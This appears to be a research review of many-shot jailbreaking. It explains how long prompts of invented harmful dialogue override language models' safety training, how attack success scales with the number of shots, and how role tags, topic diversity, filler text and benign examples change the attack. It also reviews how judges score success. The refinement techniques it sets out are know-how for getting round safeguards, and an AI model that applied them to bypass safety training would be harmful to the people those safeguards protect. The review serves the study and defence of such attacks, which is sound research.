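# Refinements of many-shot jailbreaking and what drives their success

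## How many-shot attacks work and how their success is measured

Many-shot jailbreaking is a method of getting a large language model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented dialogue, in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and puts the real question at the end. Each invented question and answer is a "shot", or demonstration. A few-shot attack uses up to about sixteen shots, while a many-shot attack uses dozens to hundreds. The standard account is *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), which measured how the attack strengthens as shots are added. Researchers have since altered nearly every part of the prompt to try to strengthen the attack or shorten the prompt.

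The attack became practical because context windows grew. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's public summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), it was around 4,000 tokens (the length of a long essay) at the start of 2023 and a million or more for some models a year later.

### In-context learning, safety training and chat templates

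A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers first train it on large amounts of text and then train it again to behave as an assistant. This second stage includes supervised fine-tuning on sample answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or another model prefer, including refusals of dangerous requests. This safety training makes harmful answers much less probable but does not remove the model's ability to produce them.

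In-context learning lets a model pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If a prompt pairs "banana" with "yellow" and "grass" with "green", a capable model will complete "sky" with "blue". The effect disappears when the prompt is removed. In general, the user supplies k examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), followed by a new input, and the model continues the mapping from x to y. In a jailbreak, the inputs are harmful requests and the outputs are compliant answers. These examples demonstrate compliance in general, so they need not be about the same subject as the final request.

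Software converts each conversation into a single stream of tokens using a chat template, a fixed markup that shows where system, user and assistant messages begin and end. This lets a chat model distinguish its own words from the user's. Roles can be labeled with typed role tags or with special tokens. A typed role tag, such as "User:", consists of ordinary tokens that also occur in interviews and play scripts. A special token is a reserved item in the model's vocabulary that the template inserts at message boundaries and that ordinary writing never produces.

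Anyone can type a role tag into a message, but an attacker's ability to insert special tokens depends on how the model is run. Someone running an open-weight model can insert them easily because they assemble the whole input, whereas a hosted service can strip them out or convert them to plain text. The distinction was less clear for Claude 2.0, the main model in the 2024 study, because the baseline prompt used the same user and assistant tags that the model had seen in fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues note that the plain form of the attack needs API access, since consumer chat products do not let a user insert a fictitious dialogue history.

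### Few-shot predecessors

The idea predates long context windows. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) included "few-shot hacking" in a taxonomy of jailbreaks. In its sentiment classification example, the attacker supplies sentences with the wrong labels, and the model then mislabels new ones. The examples change the task without any explicit instruction to disobey.

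Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, turned this into an attack on safety training. They placed between 1 and 20 harmful question-and-answer pairs before the target request and tested four models on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests. On GPT-4 the attack succeeded 1% of the time at 5 shots, 46% at 10 and 81% at 20. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, the success rate rose from 1% without an attack to 87% at 10 shots. Wei and colleagues also drew their demonstrations from AdvBench, which may have raised these rates. On HarmBench, a separate benchmark, the success rate on GPT-4 was 65% at 20 shots. The small open models could not be tested beyond 15 shots because no more fit in their 4,096-token context window.

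Wei and colleagues also offered a theory of why so few examples suffice. They treat the model's output distribution as a mixture,

P = λ·P_H + (1 − λ)·P_S,

where P_H generates harmful answers, P_S generates safe ones, and λ is the small weight that remains on the harmful part after safety training. Each harmful answer in the prompt is more probable under P_H than under P_S, by at least Δ on a logarithmic scale, so each demonstration shifts weight towards P_H. It then takes no more than about

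k = (1/Δ)·(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

demonstrations to bring the expected harmfulness of the answer within ε of what P_H alone would give. Safety training that made λ a thousand times smaller would add only about 7/Δ demonstrations to that number. The proof assumes, however, that earlier dialogue has no effect on either component taken by itself, which is a considerable simplification. It also implies that the remaining gap shrinks exponentially with each added shot, and the curves that Anil and colleagues later measured fall a good deal more slowly than that.

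### The baseline attack of 2024

Anil and colleagues generated their demonstrations with a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has had no harmlessness training. They shuffled the resulting pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and the target model, appended the real request and sent everything as a single query. The baseline prompt contains no optimised text or persuasion, and only the number of shots varies.

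"Many-shot Jailbreaking" tested the attack in three settings. The first used four categories of requests that violate providers' usage policies. The second used yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy. The third used harmless questions, with demonstrations in which an assistant insults the user. Most experiments used Claude 2.0, and the psychopathy experiments also used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B.

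The headline result is that on Claude 2.0 the attack did not work at all with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. The detailed figures for the policy-violating requests show a gradual climb between those points:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
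| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The longest prompts in the table still failed on more than half of the violent or hateful requests, so "consistently" overstates the attack's success in this setting. The word fits the other settings better, where the success rate on insults passed 50% at around 8 shots and 90% at 256, and about 128 shots brought all five models close to 100% on the psychopathy questions. The number of shots an attack needs therefore depends heavily on the request. A separate part of the team later reran the attack on HarmBench with its own code, again on Claude 2.0, and found that it beat every other jailbreak in that benchmark.

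All five models date from 2023, and developers have since replaced them. Anthropic had briefed other developers and added mitigations to its own systems by the time of publication. The percentages above are evidence of how the attack works, but only weak evidence of how often it would succeed on a model released in 2026.

### The power law

Success rates near zero carry almost no information about whether an attack is getting stronger. Anil and colleagues therefore also tracked the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer, a measure of how improbable the model finds it. Across all three settings the NLL followed the same kind of curve:

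NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots. C sets the starting level, because at one shot n^(−α) equals 1 and the NLL is C + K. The exponent α determines how quickly the NLL falls as shots are added. K is a floor that the curve approaches but never reaches. If K is zero, taking logarithms gives log NLL = log C − α·log n, which is a straight line on a log-log plot, so researchers call C (or its logarithm) the intercept and α the slope.

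The two parameters have very different consequences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that K = 0 and α = 0.2, and that some refinement of the prompt cuts C by 20% while leaving the slope alone. The refined attack reaches the old NLL at n′ shots, where

0.8·C·(n′)^(−0.2) = C·256^(−0.2), so n′ = 256 × 0.8^(1/0.2) = 256 × 0.8⁵.

Since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33, n′ is about 84, so cutting the intercept by one-fifth removes about two-thirds of the shots. The effect is larger when the slope is flatter. With α = 0.1, the same cut would reduce 256 shots to about 27, while with α = 0.5 it would reduce them only to about 164. Lowering the intercept can therefore greatly reduce the number of shots an attack needs, even when the slope doesn't change.

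Making the slope steeper by raising α from 0.20 to 0.25 in this example, with C unchanged, also brings 256 shots down to about 84. But a lower intercept reduces the number of shots by the same proportion at every length, while a steeper slope gives a larger proportional reduction at greater lengths. A baseline of 1,000 shots would fall to about 330 with the lower intercept and about 250 with the steeper slope. The effect of a refinement or a defence therefore depends on which parameter it changes. Anil and colleagues found that changes of dialogue format and ordinary safety training both mostly shifted the intercept.

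The formula has limits. It is undefined at zero shots, so the "zero-shot" level that the intercept supposedly represents is an extrapolation. For very short prompts Anil and colleagues found a better description in a bounded version,

NLL = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K,

where n_c is a further fitted constant that marks roughly where the decline sets in. They concede that it may fit well simply because it has an extra parameter.

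The same researchers found similar power laws when they gave a model harmless demonstrations from six question-answering datasets on subjects such as logic and trivia. This supports the view that many-shot jailbreaking is in-context learning applied to a harmful pattern, though different mechanisms can produce similar curves. Two years later, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) still describes the specific mechanism as unexplained. Its own account builds on research that interprets in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, in which processing the examples has an effect similar to a few steps of training on them.

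### Measuring success

To compute the NLL, researchers take a stored harmful answer, place the demonstrations and the question before it, and add up the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. They then average over many questions. With natural logarithms, an answer with probability 0.9 has an NLL of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 has an NLL of about 4.6. The NLL falls as an attack improves, long before the attack first succeeds. Computing it requires access to the model's probabilities, which Anil and colleagues lacked for Google DeepMind's models, so they left those models out.

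An NLL also measures the likelihood of only one particular answer, although the model could comply in many other ways. It is summed over tokens, so it depends on the answer's length. The yes-or-no questions gave values well below 1 at high shot counts, while the paragraph-long answers to policy-violating requests gave values in the hundreds. NLLs should therefore be compared only within one dataset, and a given drop in NLL does not correspond to a fixed increase in successful attacks.

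The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds. The result depends on the judge, the procedure that labels each response a success or a failure. The simplest judge is a keyword check, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Other judges are language models that classify each response. Anil and colleagues prompted Claude 2.0 with about a dozen labelled examples and found that it agreed with human labels about 98% of the time on 2,000 test cases. On AdvBench, Wei and colleagues combined a keyword check with a fine-tuned judge model and had people settle the conflicts.

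An attack's measured success rate can depend on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight attacks on three open models with three different judges. An attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic scored 96.0% by keyword matching, but 2.7% with a model judge that also rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

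One of the eight attacks was the in-context attack of Wei and colleagues, with 20 demonstrations. Its success rate on Vicuna was 40% by keywords, 4% by a fine-tuned classifier and 44% by the model judge. Unmodified requests succeeded 30%, 4% and 24% of the time, so the demonstrations added 10, 0 and 20 percentage points. The attack failed completely on Llama 2, whereas Wei and colleagues had reported 58% success with 10 shots. Context length may explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues ran Vicuna and Llama 2 with a context length of 2,048 tokens. Wei and colleagues could fit at most 15 shots into a window twice that size, so part of a 20-shot prompt may have fallen outside the smaller window.

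Responses to many-shot prompts are also harder to judge because the prompts already contain hundreds of harmful answers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes tests with up to 256 shots on models from which the researchers had removed some weights. They had planned to use a refusal-phrase check and Llama-Guard-3, a model that detects harmful content, but neither reliably separated the altered models from the originals. A damaged model may repeat material from the prompt without answering the question, and a judge that looks only for harmful content will count the repetition as a success. The researchers switched to StrongREJECT, which scores refusals as zero and otherwise rates how specific and convincing the answer is. An intact model presumably repeats the prompt less, but the problem could affect any many-shot result that relies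 only on a content detector.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort comparisons. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the expected ASR equals the judge's true-positive rate times the real success rate, plus its false-positive rate times the real failure rate. In their example, an attack really succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the judge makes more false positives than false negatives on one system and the reverse on the other, so the reported rates are 60% and 46%. The same can happen with two versions of an attack if one makes the model produce responses that the judge tends to misread.

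The number of attempts affects the measured success rate as much as the judge does. Many studies count a request as broken if any of several responses succeeds. (Papers on measurement often call a single attempt "one-shot", where "shot" means an attempt, not a demonstration.) If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^m, so a 20% chance per attempt becomes 49% over three attempts. This formula applies to each request separately, not to an average across requests. If half the requests have a 40% chance per attempt and the other half have no chance, the average is still 20%, but the expected success rate over three attempts is only 39%.

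Sending a model the same plain request many times can work almost as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of 160 unmodified requests from Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, which makes output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, and some of the 160 requests were hardly harmful, so the 83% somewhat overstates how well resampling works. Still, if a refinement is counted as successful when any of several attempts works, its success rate shows little until it is compared with that of a simpler attack given the same number of attempts.

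### Four families of refinement

Later work modifies the baseline in four ways. Some attacks change the dialogue markup, for example by swapping or renaming the role tags. Others insert the target model's own special tokens so that the invented exchanges resemble real conversation turns. A third group rewords the demonstrations or selects which ones to include. A fourth combines the shots with a separate jailbreak, such as an instruction to begin the answer compliantly. Published attacks often mix these methods. For instance, *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (2024) pairs special tokens with a random search over demonstrations. Measuring how much each component contributes requires an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time.

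## Scaling experiments on dialogue format and mismatched topics

The earliest ablations of many-shot jailbreaking come from the original 2024 study. Anil and colleagues changed one property of the demonstrations at a time and measured the attack again on Claude 2.0 at a range of shot counts. In one experiment, they changed the speaker labels and measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of stored answers. In another, they changed the topic of the demonstrations and counted harmful responses.

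### What NLL and success counts can detect

The NLL is most useful relative to success counts when prompts are short. For requests about illegal or regulated goods, Claude 2.0 gave no harmful answers at up to 8 shots. The published rates move in steps of 0.39 percentage points, which implies about 256 test questions, and zero successes in 256 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. Such a test would almost certainly miss a refinement that tripled the success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. The NLL curve for the same category starts at one shot and could show the change.

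Anil and colleagues also arranged the calculation to reduce noise. A language model processes a prompt from left to right, so one pass over a prompt with k demonstrations yields an NLL for each of the k answers, given the pairs before it. Neighbouring points on the curve therefore share many question-and-answer pairs, and chance differences between questions affect its shape less. This method introduces some bias, which disappears as the number of questions grows.

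Because the NLL grows with the length of the stored answers, slopes are easier to compare across datasets than intercepts. When K is zero, doubling the length roughly doubles C, which sets the intercept, but doesn't change α, which sets the slope. Anil and colleagues found similar exponents for all four categories of policy-violating requests, despite large differences in content. Answer length can't easily explain that similarity, but it may explain part of the gap between the categories' intercepts. The format experiment largely avoids this length effect because new role tags don't change the length of the answers.

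The insults dataset shows that the NLL of particular answers can be a poor measure of harm. Even at shot counts where most of the model's responses were insulting, the stored answers had NLLs of around 130, so the model had a probability below 10⁻⁵⁶ of producing any one of them word for word.

### Changed role tags

The baseline prompt repeats the same user and assistant tags throughout. A provider could watch for that repetition and refuse such prompts, so Anil and colleagues tested whether the attack depended on it. They made three variants:

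- The first swapped the tags, so that each question carried the assistant's label and each answer carried the user's.
- The second translated the tags into another language.
- The third replaced them with "Question" and "Answer".

They ran all three on the insults dataset, which pairs 568 harmless questions written by people with abusive answers from a helpful-only model.

It is unclear whether the second variant involved translating whole dialogues or only their tags. In their April 2024 preprint, Anil and colleagues describe translating "the dialogues", but the conference version, published later that year, refers only to the tags. The later wording is presumably a correction. It fits the purpose of the experiment better, because translating entire dialogues would change much more than the format, and translation is itself a jailbreak.

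All three variants shifted the intercept substantially and left the slope roughly unchanged. Anil and colleagues write that the changes "appear to increase the effectiveness" of the attack. They had expected a provider's monitoring to force attackers into unusual formats, and concluded that such attackers would still succeed with long enough prompts. If the intercept is lower, these attackers would also need fewer shots.

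The unchanged slope is informative because the method can detect differences in how quickly a model learns from its prompt. When Anil and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family in the same study, the larger ones had steeper slopes on many tasks.

The evidence for the format result is thin, however. It is a plot of four curves without error bars, with shot counts marked only up to 32, so the claim about much longer prompts is an extrapolation. In the conference version's checklist, Anil and colleagues defend omitting error bars by arguing that a trend seen on several datasets is worth more than a precise result on one. This is reasonable for the power law, which they found on every task they tried, but not for the format comparison, which used a single dataset and a single model.

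They suggested that the attack is stronger because the altered prompts may lie outside the safety training data. If a model has learned to refuse mainly in conversations with standard tags, its refusals may be weaker in other formats. They did not test this explanation. One test would be to train the model to refuse in the altered formats too, then check whether those formats still strengthen the attack.

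There is a more specific explanation for the swapped tags. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) note in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that, in chat models, text marked as the user's comes from outside the model and may contain rude words or harmful requests, while training optimises the text marked as the assistant's. With the tags swapped, the insults appear under the user's label, where the model has had little training to avoid them. This could make the insults more probable even if the format were familiar, but it wouldn't explain why the "Question" and "Answer" labels also seemed to help.

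Ackerman and Panickssery also ran their own experiment, in which new tags had the opposite effect. (Panickssery also co-authored the 2024 study.) They attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, using up to 48 shots. Some prompts used the model's real role tags, which are special tokens. The others used invented labels, as an attacker would have to if the provider stripped out those tokens. The researchers drew these labels at random from a set of plausible ones and kept them consistent within each prompt.

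The invented tags made the attack significantly weaker at the maximum number of shots on all four datasets. They also flattened the slope on the three datasets of harmful requests, which the 2024 format experiment did not cover. On the fourth dataset, insults taken from Anil and colleagues, the slope was −0.013 with both kinds of tag. In the 2024 experiment, new tags also left the slope on insults unchanged, but they strengthened the attack.

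Ackerman and Panickssery also had two language models judge the responses to the longest prompts, and found that the invented labels eliminated successful jailbreaks on three of the four datasets. On one dataset of harmful requests, the logarithm of the average NLL per token rose only from −0.11 to −0.06. A small change in NLL can therefore accompany a large change in behaviour, which is a reason to report both.

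Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. On Llama, removing the special tokens renamed the speakers and also turned what had looked like genuine earlier turns into text inside a single user message. The swapped variant on Claude 2.0 kept the standard tags and only exchanged them. Llama-3.1-8B is also a small model, and larger models may adapt better to unfamiliar labels if they learn faster from their prompts. Anil and colleagues found signs inside one model that it learns within a few exchanges which new label stands for the assistant. Neither study separates these factors. The 2024 result is good evidence that the attack on Claude 2.0 did not depend on the standard tags, but weak evidence that unusual tags strengthen many-shot attacks in general.

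### Demonstrations on other topics

In most of the 2024 experiments, the demonstrations and the final question came from the same dataset. A real attacker may not have suitable examples, because someone seeking dangerous knowledge can't write sample answers that contain it. Anil and colleagues therefore tested prompts with demonstrations from one distribution, D, and a final question from another, D*.

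The final questions came from the "deception" category, which covers requests such as help with disinformation or fake reviews. The baseline prompts drew all their demonstrations from the same category. A second set drew them only from "discrimination", and a third drew them from every category except deception. The attack failed with discrimination alone but matched the baseline's success rate with the mixture.

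Anil and colleagues concluded that the demonstrations need not match the request as long as they are diverse, and that a sufficiently long and diverse prompt could serve as a "universal" jailbreak, one that works for any request. An attacker could then reuse a single prompt without knowing anything about the subject. This would also weaken any defence that looks for demonstrations related to the final question.

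The results in their appendix are less favourable. They repeated the test for all four categories, each time taking the demonstrations from every category except the target's. The attack's effectiveness "takes a hit on most domains", they write, although it still rose steadily as they added shots. They do not name the categories where effectiveness fell. The mixture matched the baseline on deception, so that category was presumably an exception, and the main text features the most favourable case. In the conference checklist, they also list as a limitation that the jailbreak sometimes fails when the demonstrations differ from the final question.

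The appendix also leaves out the narrow condition. It compares mixed demonstrations with matching ones, but never tests a single mismatched category. The evidence that narrow demonstrations fail therefore comes from one pairing, discrimination with deception, and this pairing differs from the successful mixture in more than diversity:

- **Form of the answers.** Anil and colleagues print one sample answer from each of several categories. The discrimination sample is a paragraph of argument, while the others are numbered instructions. If the samples are typical, the failed prompts demonstrated a different kind of answer from the one that deception requests usually call for.
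- **Closeness of topic.** One of the paper's lists of categories includes abusive or fraudulent content, and the policy description for deception also mentions fraudulent schemes. The table of success rates has no separate fraud category, so it is unclear whether the mixture contained such examples. If it did, some of the demonstrations were close to the target topic after all.

A prompt containing only requests about regulated goods would have helped settle the matter. It would be as narrow as the discrimination prompt, but its answers would probably be instructions. If it succeeded against deception requests, the form of the answers would be a better explanation than diversity, and if it failed, the case for diversity would be much stronger.

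Anil and colleagues did not publish NLL curves for the mismatched prompts, so it is unclear whether the discrimination demonstrations had no effect on deception requests or a much weaker one that would have needed more shots.

### The HarmBench runs

A separate part of Anil and colleagues' team reran the attack on HarmBench and also varied the topic of the demonstrations. They used 200 requests in six categories, from cybercrime to harassment. HarmBench's developers had published 18 models' responses to earlier attacks. These included compliant answers to all 200 requests, which the team used as demonstrations. GPT-4 judged the results, having agreed with the benchmark's own labels on 91% of a large sample of earlier responses.

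With 128 demonstrations drawn at random from all categories, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. The best previous result for Claude 2.0 on HarmBench was 2%. When the demonstrations instead all came from the same category as the final request, the success rate rose, mostly when there were few shots, but Anil and colleagues write that this "neither makes nor breaks the attack".

The HarmBench runs confirm that a mixed prompt works on different requests and with different code. The main text describes them as replicating the finding about the importance of diversity, but they do not confirm that diversity itself makes the attack stronger, because they include no prompts whose demonstrations all come from a single mismatched category. The random mixture could also contain demonstrations from the target's own category, which the original experiment deliberately excluded.

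The comparison the team did make favours matching topics over diversity. HarmBench has too few distinct requests per category to fill a long prompt, so the same-category version had to repeat some. Its demonstrations were less varied in topic and wording, yet they worked better. Anil and colleagues also noticed that the categories with the lowest success rates had the fewest distinct requests, and so appeared least often in the random prompts. They treat this as a flaw that may have led them to understate the attack's strength. The pattern would also fit the idea that matching demonstrations help, although those categories may simply have been harder to attack.

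The original experiment and the HarmBench runs are compatible if a matching topic helps most in short prompts and matters less as the number of varied demonstrations grows. Later experiments on other models found that topic hardly matters. For Claude 2.0, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that an attack can succeed without demonstrations on the target topic, though usually less often.

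## Experiments that replace the harmful demonstrations with other text

If a many-shot attack works because the model learns from harmful examples, harmless text of the same length should have much less effect. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* by replacing the harmful demonstrations with safe ones, essays, nonsense, or one pair repeated hundreds of times. They concluded that context length is the main factor and that content hardly matters, but their appendix tables show large differences between contents at the same length. The experiments also don't show whether harmless text alone can jailbreak a model, because every prompt with harmless text also contained a jailbreaking instruction.

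### Models, requests and fillings

Kim and colleagues attacked Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (7, 14 and 72 billion). Each prompt began with an instruction, followed by up to about 128,000 tokens of filler text and then the real request. In all the substitution experiments, the instruction was to play an AI without restrictions.

The experiments used only the 50 requests that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o all refused under a neutral instruction with no examples. Each condition was run five times, with the examples reshuffled each time, and GPT-4o judged the answers. On a sample of 500 harmful question-and-answer pairs, GPT-4o had identified harmful responses with 96% accuracy.

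With 50 requests, each one counts for two percentage points, and a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The published error bars are much narrower because they mostly measure variation from the reshuffling. Under the judge's instructions, agreeing to a request was also a strong sign of harm, so some of the successes may be answers that agreed to help but contained nothing useful.

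The fillings were:

- harmful pairs on mixed topics, in three sets that reached full length with 128, 512 or 2,048 pairs;
- harmful pairs on a single topic, in six sets of roughly 800 to 1,000 pairs;
- 512 safe pairs from a general instruction dataset, or an equal mix of safe and harmful pairs;
- essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham;
- Lorem Ipsum, the pseudo-Latin that designers use as placeholder text, either as prose or arranged as questions and answers;
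- one harmful or safe pair, repeated 512 times.

### Results at full length

The table gives the ASR for each filling at about 128,000 tokens, with the persona instruction in place. The row for mixed topics uses the set of 512 pairs.

| Filling | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Harmful, mixed topics | 87% | 14% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 85% |
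| Harmful, single topic (range of six) | 46–96% | 32–72% | 0–8% | 0% | 0–2% | 43–100% |
| Half harmful, half safe | 50% | 1% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Safe | 71% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 33% |
| Essays | 68% | 16% | 9% | 9% | 0% | 15% |
| Nonsense pairs | 10% | 12% | 3% | 5% | 4% | 76% |
| Nonsense prose | 18% | 27% | 7% | 7% | 5% | 95% |
| One harmful pair repeated | 4% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 79% |
| One safe pair repeated | 8% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 1% | 85% |

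Only two of the six models, Qwen 7B and Llama 70B, became much easier to attack at full length with most kinds of filler text. The attack success rate stayed below 15% on the two small Llama models and Qwen 72B, whatever the text. On Qwen 14B, the persona instruction alone succeeded 36% of the time, and most kinds of filler text lowered that rate.

Content mattered a great deal in the two models that responded to length, though in different ways. Qwen 7B was vulnerable to varied, meaningful text, whether harmful or not, while nonsense and repetition left it close to its starting rate. On Llama 70B, nonsense and repetition worked about as well as harmful examples, while safe pairs and essays did much worse. Safe examples beat harmful ones on the 70B model from 1 to 64 examples but not from 128 upwards, although Kim and colleagues write that they did so on the Llama models at every length.

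The best evidence that length matters comes from the three mixed-topic sets. At full length, they succeeded 64–92% of the time on Qwen 7B and 80–88% on Llama 70B, even though the number of pairs differed between sets by a factor of sixteen. At half that length, the rates were only 4–22% and 3–31%, so most of the increase came with the last doubling, close to the limit of the context window.

At shorter lengths, the number of examples mattered more. With about 8,000 tokens of filling, the attack on Llama 70B succeeded 6% of the time with 8 long pairs, 2% with 32 medium ones and 68% with 128 short ones. Lengthening the prompt could also weaken the attack. On Llama 3.2 3B, 256 single-topic pairs (roughly 30,000 to 40,000 tokens) gave success rates from 32% to 100% across the six topics, but at full length the rate was zero for all six.

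The results with repeated pairs also show that content matters. On Llama 70B, repeating a single harmful example gave an average rate of 32%, with a standard deviation of 31 points between runs. The appendix lists five pairs of each kind, and shuffling identical copies changes nothing, so the differences between runs presumably come from using different pairs.

An appendix reports results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only commercial model in the study, with its safety filters turned off. The attack succeeded 14% of the time with no examples and 31% with 512 harmful ones. Long text without varied harmful examples made the attack weaker. Its success rate fell to 3% with a repeated safe pair, 1% with a repeated harmful pair, and below 1% with the longest essay text tested.

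### The persona instruction

Safe text had its largest effect in very short prompts. One safe pair, about 250 tokens, raised the success rate on Llama 70B from 3% to 83%, compared with 47% for one harmful pair. The rate with safe pairs stayed above 80% up to 8 examples and fell to zero at 256. Essays reached 91% at about 8,000 tokens before also losing most of their effect. Kim and colleagues describe the general pattern as an early weak point, a decline and a rebound near maximum length.

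The early peak comes at only a few hundred tokens, so something other than context length must explain it. The most likely cause is the persona instruction, because harmful examples had almost no effect in short prompts with a neutral instruction. One possible explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that models have learned to refuse when a suspicious instruction comes directly before a harmful request. A little ordinary text between the two would hide this pattern, while more text might weaken the instruction itself, which would explain the decline.

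The rebound with long harmful prompts did not need the persona, since 512 harmful examples with the neutral instruction still succeeded 92% of the time on Qwen 7B and 78% on Llama 70B. The study has no such runs for safe pairs, essays, nonsense or repeated examples. Its claim that random text can get around safety training is therefore supported only for random text combined with a jailbreaking instruction.

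### Length against diversity

Kim and colleagues also found that demonstrations on mixed topics had no consistent advantage over demonstrations on a single topic. Anil and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that diverse demonstrations worked on requests outside the demonstrated topics, while narrow ones failed. Kim's team suggest that the results differ because they took their examples from public datasets, whereas Anil's team had an unrestricted model write new ones. If an attack depends on harmful patterns that the target model has not seen, public examples might be too familiar to work well.

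Their data partly support this idea. To fill the single-topic sets, they added unanswered questions from five datasets and had an uncensored model write the answers, so only the single-topic sets contained new material. On Qwen 14B, all six single-topic sets beat all three mixed-topic sets at full length, scoring 32–72% against 2–14%. The number of examples doesn't explain that gap, because the mixed-topic set with 2,048 pairs reached only 9%.

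The same difference makes the study a poor test of diversity, since the new answers in the single-topic sets could have cancelled any advantage of mixed topics. A cleaner test would draw the single-topic and mixed sets from the same source. The HarmBench runs on Claude 2.0 don't resolve the question either. Their demonstrations were public, but HarmBench appeared in 2024, after the model's release, so the examples were probably not in its training data.

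Both teams counted harmful responses, so the choice of measure can't explain their disagreement, but it does affect how to interpret the zeros in the table. On Llama 8B, Kim and colleagues found that the NLL of harmful answers fell steadily as they added examples, while the ASR stayed near zero at most shot counts. They take this as a reason to distrust the NLL, which tends to fall as context grows, but the examples may have had an effect too weak to show up in 50 outcomes. Measuring the NLL of the same answers after essays or nonsense of equal length would help distinguish the two explanations.

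The two teams also tested different requests. Kim's team used the same 50 requests for every single-topic set of demonstrations, so some requests may have matched the demonstrations' topic, which could not happen with the narrow prompts on Claude 2.0. But with Llama 70B, the crime demonstrations succeeded on all 50 requests, so unless every request was about crime, narrow demonstrations must have worked on other topics.

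Discrimination was again one of the weaker topics, with a success rate of 43% on Llama 70B, where the other five topics reached 78–100%. It was also the weakest on Qwen 14B. This is consistent with the idea that the narrow prompts on Claude 2.0 may have failed because of something particular to discrimination examples. Kim's results are good evidence that attacks do not generally need varied topics, but they do not show that length matters more than content.

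### Safe and harmful examples after different kinds of training

Kim and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B with its base model, the version before instruction tuning. Instruction tuning made the model more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to safe ones, which the base model had resisted.

A plausible reason is that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. If that training used only harmful demonstrations, the model may have learned to become cautious when it sees them, and safe examples would not trigger the same caution. But the evidence is weak, and it comes from only one small model. The base model's results appear only as a plot, and the tuned model's highest rates were 10% with harmful examples and 22% with safe ones, a difference of six requests.

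A larger experiment on the same tuned model found the opposite. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, varied the numbers of harmful and benign examples separately and tested 1,404 harmful requests. They placed the examples in earlier turns of the conversation and describe no persona instruction. To measure the effect of each kind, they fitted

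log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁·log(N_h + 1) + β₂·log(N_b + 1),

where N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and benign examples. If the model simply learned that the assistant always complies, both kinds should help the attack equally. If only harmful examples matter, β₂ should be zero. A negative β₂ means that benign examples make the attack weaker.

β₂ was −0.18 on Llama 3.1 8B and −0.20 on Google's Gemma 4 31B. If the logarithms are natural, adding 31 benign examples would roughly halve the odds of compliance on both models. OLMo 3.1 32B showed no clear effect. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, β₂ was slightly positive, at 0.03, but that model rarely complied in any condition.

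Benign examples also lengthen the prompt, so if length were the main factor, adding them should have strengthened the attack on every model. But the experiment probably doesn't reach the lengths at which Kim's rates jumped, because Dai and Patel capped each example at 2,000 characters, and even 128 of them would come to around 64,000 tokens. They also used new answers from a model whose refusals had been removed, so the persona instruction is not the only possible reason for the different result on Llama 8B.

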